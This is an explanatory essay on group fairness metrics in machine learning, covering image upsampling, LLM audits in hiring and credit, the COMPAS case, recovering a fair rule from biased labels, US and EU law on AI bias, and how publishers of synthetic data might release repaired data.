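A generator that sharpens a blurred photograph has to invent detail, which may change the person's apparent race. Jalal and colleagues (2021) proposed fairness definitions for this task in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*. Let x be the true image, y the blurred one and x̂ the restored one, and let Cᵢ be the set of images that show group i.

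- **Representation demographic parity:** P(x̂ ∈ Cᵢ | x ∈ Cᵢ) is the same for every group.
- **Proportional representation:** P(x̂ ∈ Cᵢ) = P(x ∈ Cᵢ) for every group.
- **Conditional proportional representation:** P(x̂ ∈ Cᵢ | y) = P(x ∈ Cᵢ | y) for every group and every blurred image.

Representation demographic parity compares how often people from each group still appear to belong to that group after their images are restored. Because it depends on each person's true group, it is closer to equality of opportunity than to demographic parity, despite its name.

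When two groups differ in size, a generator can satisfy both representation demographic parity and proportional representation only if it never changes anyone's group. Proportional representation keeps each group's total the same, so the number of people mistakenly moved must be equal in both directions. Representation demographic parity requires the same rate of mistakes in each group, which means more people are moved out of the larger group than out of the smaller one.

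Suppose 100 photographs, 80 from Group 1 and 20 from Group 0, are so blurred that nothing in them reveals the group. The table shows the average results of three ways to restore them.

| Method | Restored as Group 0 | Group 1 kept | Group 0 kept | Mistakes | Definitions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the likeliest group | 0 | 100% | 0% | 20 | None |
| Choose Group 0 with probability 0.2 | 20 | 80% | 20% | 32 | Both kinds of proportional representation |
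| Toss a fair coin | 50 | 50% | 50% | 50 | Representation demographic parity |

The middle row is an example of posterior sampling. Instead of looking for the single best restoration, the generator draws one at random from all the images that could have produced the blurred one, in proportion to

P(x | y) ∝ P(y | x) P(x)

P(y | x) describes how blurring works, and P(x) is the generator's learned distribution of sharp images. If both are right, x̂ has the same distribution as x for any given y, so conditional proportional representation holds. Averaging over all blurred images then gives ordinary proportional representation. Sampling this way gets the group wrong more often than always choosing the most likely group, but at most twice as often when there are two groups.

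Posterior sampling also doesn't require anyone to define the groups. Jalal and colleagues consider this important because there is no correct way to separate groups such as South and East Asians. They show that representation demographic parity depends heavily on how the groups are defined. For a completely uninformative photograph, it requires every group to appear equally often. Half of the restorations must therefore look Asian if the groups are white and Asian, but two thirds must if Asian is split into South and East Asian. If the real population is half white, a quarter South Asian and a quarter East Asian, posterior sampling reproduces those shares and so satisfies conditional proportional representation under either grouping.

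However, the guarantee depends on P(x), which a generator learns from its training images. Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of skewed training images in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*. They trained five methods on a racially balanced set of about 87,000 faces and again on a subset of about 20,000 that was more than 80% white. They then tested the methods on 200 faces from each of seven racial categories, shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels.

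Each category's share is its rate of correct restoration divided by the sum of all seven rates. The representation demographic parity score is the largest difference between any share and one seventh, so zero is ideal. Each cell below gives the score for skewed training images first, then for balanced ones.

| Method | Faces whose race changed | Parity score |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65%, 59% | 0.16, 0.10 |
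| pSp | 56%, 37% | 0.15, 0.07 |
| fair-pSp | 46%, 30% | 0.11, 0.05 |
| Posterior sampling | 33%, 31% | 0.05, 0.04 |
| DDRM | 68%, 36% | 0.27, 0.04 |

Posterior sampling changed least when the training images were skewed. DDRM, a diffusion method, had the worst parity score with skewed training images and one of the two best with balanced ones. Its scores with skewed training imply that about nine in ten white faces stayed white, while only about one in five other faces kept their race. No method passed a statistical test for fairness, even with balanced training images.

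Laszkiewicz and colleagues also restored faces that they had averaged and shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels to remove almost all information about race. Judging by the scores, after training on imbalanced data, about 71% of posterior sampling's restorations were labelled white, compared with 94% for DDRM and 97% for PULSE. Posterior sampling therefore roughly reproduced the imbalance in its training images, as the theory predicts, while the other two methods exaggerated it. Reproducing the imbalance is proportional representation with respect to the training set, but it does little to help people from groups that the training set mostly leaves out.

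These measures depend only on whether a classifier still recognises the person's group. A classifier can do this even when the face is badly distorted, so *Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration* (2024) also compares how realistic the restored images are for each group.

### Text and decisions by language models

If a language model writes a story about a nurse, there is no correct sex for the character, so one can only compare the shares of male and female characters, as with images. If the model screens CVs or loan applications, it acts as a classifier, and all three metrics apply, provided someone knows the true outcomes.

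Results for one kind of output may not hold for another, so Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested CV summaries and applicant rankings separately in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*. They found notable biases, especially in the retrieval of applicants. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) say it remains unclear whether reducing social bias in a model's writing makes its decisions fairer, because group fairness depends on the people the model is deciding about.

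Many audits of decisions use matched pairs, which don't require true outcomes. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares callback rates for paired Black and white applicants across about 6,000 job postings. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a language model judged 1,500 pairs of credit applications with typically white or typically Black names. It approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names, and the two decisions differed in only 22 pairs.

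This is good evidence that the names made little difference to those decisions. But matching gives both groups the same incomes and credit scores, and these may differ between groups of real applicants. A model that ignores names could still have a large demographic parity gap among real applicants, and the test can't measure the model's error rates for them.

Equal selection rates also do not show whether a model chooses well. To test this, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built pairs of CVs in which one candidate was clearly better. They wrote the CVs from 186 job descriptions and added or removed relevant qualifications. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate 96% of the time. They also propose comparing how often a model overrates the weaker candidate from each group, which resembles equalised odds because it compares error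 rates.

In other pairs the candidates were equally qualified and the models should have abstained, but they often didn't. In some occupations, including software engineering, some models favoured Black and female candidates. However, the constructed answers show which CV is stronger, not who would do the job better.

Real outcomes are sometimes available but not used to measure fairness. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), who work for the hiring software company Eightfold, compared its model with nine language models on about 10,000 real applications. Each application was labelled by whether the candidate succeeded, for example by getting an on-site interview or an offer. The researchers used these labels to measure accuracy, but the only results they reported by group were selection rates.

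Eightfold's model had an AUROC of 0.85, and its lowest selection ratio between racial groups was 0.957. GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.76 and a lowest racial ratio of 0.774, although its ratio between men and women was 0.997. Anzenberg and colleagues conclude that accuracy and fairness need not conflict. Their results support this only for demographic parity. We can't tell whether equally successful candidates had equal chances without each group's base rate and true positive rate.

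*Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026) reports two metrics against real outcomes. Lee and colleagues used a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters and the records of 471 homeless people to predict which of four levels of housing each person would reach, from staying on the street to permanent supportive housing. They grouped people by race and gender and, for each level, measured how far each group's prediction rate and true positive rate were from the rates for everyone.

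| Model | Accuracy | Average departure from parity | Average true positive departure | Largest true positive departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.174 |
| Llama, no further training | 0.232 | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.112 |
| Llama, trained on this task | 0.702 | 0.027 | 0.071 | 0.209 |
| Same, with summaries of case notes | 0.686 | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| Same, with the top predictor stressed in the prompt | 0.686 | 0.032 | 0.060 | 0.470 |

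The average departure from demographic parity hardly varies between these models, but the average true positive departure varies about sixfold, so auditing demographic parity alone would have shown little difference between them. The untrained model has the smallest average departures, but it is less accurate than random guessing among the four levels.

The differences in true positive rates are uncertain, however. Only 15% of the records, about 70 people, were set aside for testing, and men outnumbered women by about four to one. That leaves roughly 14 women spread over four outcomes, so the figure of 0.470 could depend on a handful of people.

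Language models can also fail to give a usable answer. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) defines all three gaps for predictions from tabular records and calculates accuracy only from answers that software can parse. If a model refused to answer more often for one group, gaps calculated only from parseable answers would not show that difference.

A company that uses a commercial language model usually can't retrain it but can adjust its predictions. To meet equalised odds on income data, Xian and colleagues ask the model how likely a person is to have a high income, and then how likely each race is given a high or low income. They use these probabilities as inputs to a small classifier, which they train under the fairness constraint on people whose income and race are known. The trained classifier can then be used without the race column. With fewer than 1,000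 training examples from the Adult dataset, this method balanced accuracy and fairness better than training on the original columns, but with more data the original columns did better.

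## Which metric suits which use?

The choice depends mainly on how much one trusts the labels. If the recorded outcome is a sound measure of what matters, such as whether a borrower repaid, equalised odds and equality of opportunity are usually easier to defend than demographic parity. If discrimination influenced the labels, a classifier can meet both equalised odds and equality of opportunity and still repeat that discrimination. Publishers of synthetic data must also choose a metric before they know what decisions people will use the data for.

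### When the labels record past discrimination

Suppose 60 people in each group of 100 would do a job well, but managers gave good ratings to all 60 in Group 1 and only 30 of the 60 in Group 0. A classifier that reproduces these ratings perfectly selects 60 people from Group 1 and 30 from Group 0. It meets equalised odds exactly when measured against the ratings, but its true positive rate measured against actual ability is 1 in Group 1 and 0.5 in Group 0. Demographic parity doesn't use the ratings, so it reveals the problem as a gap of 0.30 between the groups' selection rates.

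Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, which they say can hardly be discriminatory because it matches the actual outcome. This objection is weak for the managers' ratings, because a perfect predictor of those ratings would reject 30 capable people. It is much stronger for loans with accurate repayment records, where demographic parity forces a lender to make mistakes if repayment rates differ between groups.

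Demographic parity also allows careless selection in one group, as long as the selection rates match. Hardt and colleagues point out that this can happen without any bad intent when there is little training data about the group. Comparing true positive rates as well is the obvious safeguard, but it requires a trustworthy label, and the argument for using demographic parity was that no such label was available.

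If managers marked down everyone in Group 0 by about the same amount, an employer may still be able to use their ratings to rank candidates within each group and select the same share from the top of each. But if managers marked down mothers more than other women, for example, the ranking is also unreliable.

Some people defend demographic parity even when the labels are accurate, because a gap in outcomes may come from unequal schooling or pay. This argument is stronger for university places, which can help close the gap, than for loans that borrowers can't repay.

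### When prediction is worse for one group

A lender that cares only about total profit has little reason to learn how to assess a small group. Equalised odds creates a reason, because the lender can't make full use of its better predictions for the majority until it predicts equally well for the minority. Hardt and colleagues note that the cost of predicting badly for a group does not shrink in proportion to the group's size, so the incentive remains strong when the group is small.

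Equalised odds relies on the labels, so it fails in the example of the biased managers. Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that equal false positive rates have no direct connection with fairness, an objection that applies even when the labels are accurate.

In one of Long's examples, the organisers of a caving trip must exclude anyone over six feet tall, but they know only each person's stride length. A man and a woman with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall. The organisers use the same cut-off for everyone, but they wrongly exclude 40 of the 80 men who are short enough to go and 20 of the 100 women who are, giving false positive rates of 50% and 20%. To equalise the rates, they would have to exclude some women while admitting men who are just as likely to be too tall.

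Long explains the COMPAS figures in the same way. Among defendants who were not rearrested, the scores put 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants in the higher-risk category, but 51% of all Black defendants and 39% of all white defendants were rearrested. If a city used the same scores to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest, equal false positive rates would require a stricter cut-off for Black people, making it harder for them to get the money.

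Long is too general in saying that, with a calibrated score and a single cut-off, the group with the higher base rate will have the higher false positive rate. This need not be true if the score is more informative for one group. Suppose a lender's score is 1 for all 60 repayers in Group 1 and 0 for everyone else in that group. In Group 0, 40 people have a score of 0.75, of whom 30 repay, and the other 60 have a score of 0. The score is calibrated in both groups. With a cut-off of 0.7, the lender approves no defaulters in Group 1 but 10 of the 70 in Group 0, even though Group 0 has the lower base rate. The gap exists because the lender knows less about Group 0, a kind of problem that equalised odds can help expose.

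One can distinguish the two causes by plotting each group's rates as the cut-off varies and comparing the curves. If the curves coincide, the score separates repayers from defaulters equally well in both groups, and a gap at a shared cut-off probably reflects base rates. If one curve is lower, the score is less informative for that group, and better data could reduce the gap.

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, agree that equal error rates aren't necessary for fairness in every situation, but they say the same about calibration. They treat unfairness as wrongful discrimination, which usually requires that a group end up worse off. In one of their examples, uncalibrated scores in a recommendation system make one group worse off. In another, a decision maker uses uncalibrated scores with equal error rates, and neither group is worse off. An argument about which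 metric fairness requires for caving trips may therefore not apply to bail decisions.

The three metrics also can't be used to determine why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues show this with two situations. In the first, a lender adds group membership to other evidence about repayment, which looks like profiling. The second is the wealth example described earlier, with wealth as the lender's score. Score, group and outcome have the same joint distribution in both situations, so each metric gives the same result for both. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a violation as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness.

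### When selection is a benefit

Equality of opportunity protects the people with the strongest claim to a benefit, such as loan applicants who would repay. It also lets a lender use whatever it knows about defaulters, even if it knows more about those in one group.

This freedom is why equality of opportunity cost the lender 7.2% of the maximum profit in the credit-score data described earlier, while equalised odds cost 19.8%. The lender lost about 4.6 times as much by approving a defaulter as by refusing a non-defaulter.

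A single cut-off for everyone cost even less, but among people who would not have defaulted, it made loans much harder to get for Black people than for white or Asian people. Under demographic parity, loans were instead easier to get for the Black people in this group.

These figures are not a forecast for a real lender. Hardt and colleagues counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. They chose this broad measure because it made the difference between their two metrics easier to see. At the usual cut-off for the best loan rates, 18% of people defaulted on some account, but the chance of default on a particular new loan was about 2%. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) also criticises the study for giving little evidence on how equalised odds compares with other criteria.

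The main objection to equality of opportunity is that it ignores people who are wrongly selected. Hardt and colleagues reply that a lender pays for its bad loans, so it has a reason to improve its predictions for the groups it assesses badly. That reply is weaker if the lender sells its loans to someone else, or if a default does lasting damage to the borrower. In those cases false positive rates matter too, which is a reason to prefer equalised odds.

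The metric also depends on which outcome counts as positive. For bail decisions, if "not rearrested" is the positive label and a lower-risk score counts as selection, COMPAS had a true positive rate of 55.1% for Black defendants and 76.5% for white defendants, a gap of 0.21. If "rearrested" is the positive label, equality of opportunity leaves out the people whom COMPAS wrongly marked as higher risk. The first coding is closer to the metric's purpose, but it is equivalent to comparing the false positive rates that Long discusses, so Long's objection also applies to equality of opportunity.

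### Learning a good rule from bad labels

A metric that uses labels can still help when the labels are biased, as the managers' were. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that equality of opportunity can sometimes undo this kind of damage. They assume that the best possible rule selects the same share of each group and makes random mistakes at the same rate in each, so the groups have equal true base rates. The data are then distorted for the disadvantaged group only. Some of its positive members have a negative label, and some of its members are missing. A learner sees only the distorted data and picks the classifier that makes the fewest errors on them, subject to a fairness constraint that it checks on the same data.

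Suppose 300 people from Group 1 and 100 from Group 0 apply for a job, and half of each group passes a work test. Of those who pass, 80% would do the job well, compared with 20% of those who fail. The best rule is to hire the people who pass. Now suppose managers have recorded half of Group 0's good workers as bad. Of the 50 people in Group 0 who passed, the records show 20 good workers and 30 bad ones, so a classifier that minimises errors against these records rejects everyone in Group 0.

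Equality of opportunity prevents this. A classifier that rejects all of Group 0 has a true positive rate of zero for that group, so to meet the constraint it would have to reject all of Group 1 too. It would then make 175 recorded errors, compared with 95 for the best rule. The best rule meets the constraint because the managers mislabelled half of the good workers who passed and half of those who failed, which leaves its true positive rate at 0.8.

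The table shows the rates that the best rule would appear to have if one measured them on the distorted records.

| Records | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Group 0, half of the good workers recorded as bad | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Group 0, half of the good workers missing | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Only the true positive rate matches Group 1's in both cases. The best rule would violate equalised odds when labels are wrong and demographic parity when records are missing. Blum and Stangl say that demographic parity fails for wrong labels too, but this example contradicts them. Changing a label doesn't change who passed the test, so the best rule still selects half of each group. It also has fewer recorded errors than any other rule that selects the two groups at equal rates.

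The general result depends on five quantities. Let r be the disadvantaged group's share of the population and η the best rule's error rate. In the disadvantaged group, let β₁ and β₀ be the shares of positive and negative people who remain in the data, and let ν be the share of the remaining positive people who have a wrong label. Equality of opportunity recovers the best rule if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₁ − ηβ₀] > 0

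(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₀ − η(1 − 2ν)β₁] > 0

The first condition means the best rule has fewer recorded errors than rejecting everyone, and the second means it has fewer than approving everyone. For the mislabelled job records, the left-hand sides are 0.40 and 0.65. If the disadvantaged group makes up at most a quarter of the population, both conditions hold whenever η is below one third, as long as the distortion leaves some positive and some negative examples.

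The assumptions are strong, though. The managers' mistakes must be random among good workers, and the learner must have unlimited data. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal base rates may not be realistic, though they mention crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. When true base rates differ, the best rule may have unequal true positive rates, and the constraint would then exclude it. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution, provided that the most accurate classifier is fair and robust.

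Balancing the base rates, as some generators do, is less dependable. Blum and Stangl show that reweighting works when there are only wrong labels or only missing positive records, but the effects of two distortions on the base rate can cancel out. Suppose Group 0 has 120 people, and a perfect rule would select the 30 who are truly positive. If half of those 30 have a wrong label and two thirds of the 90 negative people are missing, 15 of the remaining 60 records have a positive label. The base rate is still 25%, so there is nothing to rebalance. Measured against the recorded labels, the perfect rule now makes 15 errors, the same number as rejecting the whole group.

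### What the law asks for

Neither US employment law nor the European Union's AI Act adopts any of the three metrics. The closest match is the US four-fifths guideline, which compares selection rates. Under this guideline, part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If the loan classifier were choosing employees, its ratio of 0.68 would fall below that threshold.

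However, the guideline tolerates some inequality, and an employer can still try to justify a procedure that falls short of it. According to the National Law Review, the guidelines describe how to do this by showing that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. This justification concerns whether the test predicts performance, which demographic parity does not measure.

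The US government is now trying to withdraw these guidelines. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, which prohibit practices that disadvantage a group even when no intent to discriminate is proved. The phrase "equality of opportunity" in the order's title, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, does not refer to the fairness metric. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability based on effects alone and push employers towards decisions based on race (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*).

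The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, has since sent its plan to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. On that timetable, the four-fifths guideline is still in effect at the EEOC in December 2026. The EEOC says its action would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

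Withdrawing the guidelines would not repeal Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits disparate impact in employment. The EEOC says its power to issue binding rules under Title VII covers only procedure, record-keeping and reporting. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows, a former chair of the agency, argues that the Act's disparate impact provisions cover AI hiring tools. Since 1991, the Act has also barred employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests. An employer therefore can't use, in such tests, the group-specific cut-offs that Hardt and colleagues propose, even to equalise true positive rates.

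The AI Act regulates the data more directly. The European Commission's *Article 10* page sets out the current rules for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. Developers must examine their datasets for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The article does not specify a metric or a permitted gap between groups.

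These duties can conflict. Changing accurate repayment labels to achieve demographic parity adds errors and makes the data less representative, but correcting the managers' unfair ratings could remove errors. Whether a repair helps a developer comply may therefore depend on how accurate the original labels were.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. It postponed the duties for hiring and credit systems until 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems in regulated products until 2 August 2028. It also widened the permission to use sensitive data, such as race, to detect and correct bias. Previously only providers of high-risk systems had this permission. Now organisations that deploy those systems have it too, as do providers and deployers of other AI.

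Developers may use sensitive data to find and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* page. They may not share the sensitive data with anyone else, and must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. Synthetic data are therefore one of the first things to try, but a repaired dataset would be a poor choice for finding bias because the repair may have hidden it.

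### What should a publisher release?

A bank that trains its own lending classifier can choose a metric to suit the decision it is making, but a publisher of generated data has to anticipate decisions that other people will make later. Suppose the publisher relabels Group 0's loan records so that 60% of each group appears to have repaid. A lender using these data might get more equal selection rates. But an analyst estimating losses would expect 40 defaults from 100 loans to Group 0 and see 70, and a regulator looking for a difference in repayment between the groups would find none.

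A charity might use the same records to offer debt advice to people who are likely to default. Defaulters have the strongest claim to this help, so the charity would want to reach the same share of them in each group. Swapping the positive and negative outcomes leaves demographic parity and equalised odds unchanged, but it changes what equality of opportunity requires. A publisher who repairs the data to meet the lender's version of equality of opportunity may therefore bring it no closer to meeting the charity's.

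Releasing a single repaired dataset is the simplest option, and it can protect people from users who would not have considered fairness. It makes most sense when the publisher knows the intended use and has good evidence about what is wrong with the labels. If either is missing, every user has to rely on the publisher's guess, and nobody can undo the repair without the original labels.

Releasing several versions of the data would give users more choice. DECAF and Krchova and colleagues' correction both apply the repair after training, so the publisher wouldn't have to retrain the generator for each version. If the generator is differentially private and the repairs don't use the real records again, the extra versions don't weaken the privacy guarantee. But users could choose whichever version gives the most flattering result, and studies based on different versions would be hard to compare.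 When a method changes only labels, the publisher could instead release one set of records with both the original and the repaired labels, so that users can see which records were relabelled.

With a faithful copy of the data, users can choose a metric for their own decision. They can adjust cut-offs where the law allows it, or train under an equality of opportunity constraint. Blum and Stangl's result applies to the constrained training, because their learner starts from the distorted records and constrains the classifier. Both methods require an accurate generator and users who have the group column and choose to use it.

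A faithful copy is probably the best default for general use, with a clear warning about any known problems with the labels. The publisher could also offer to test users' classifiers on real records that it keeps private and return each group's selection, true positive and false positive rates. Users could then assess any of the three metrics, though the publisher would have to limit the number of tests or add noise to the results to protect the people in those records.
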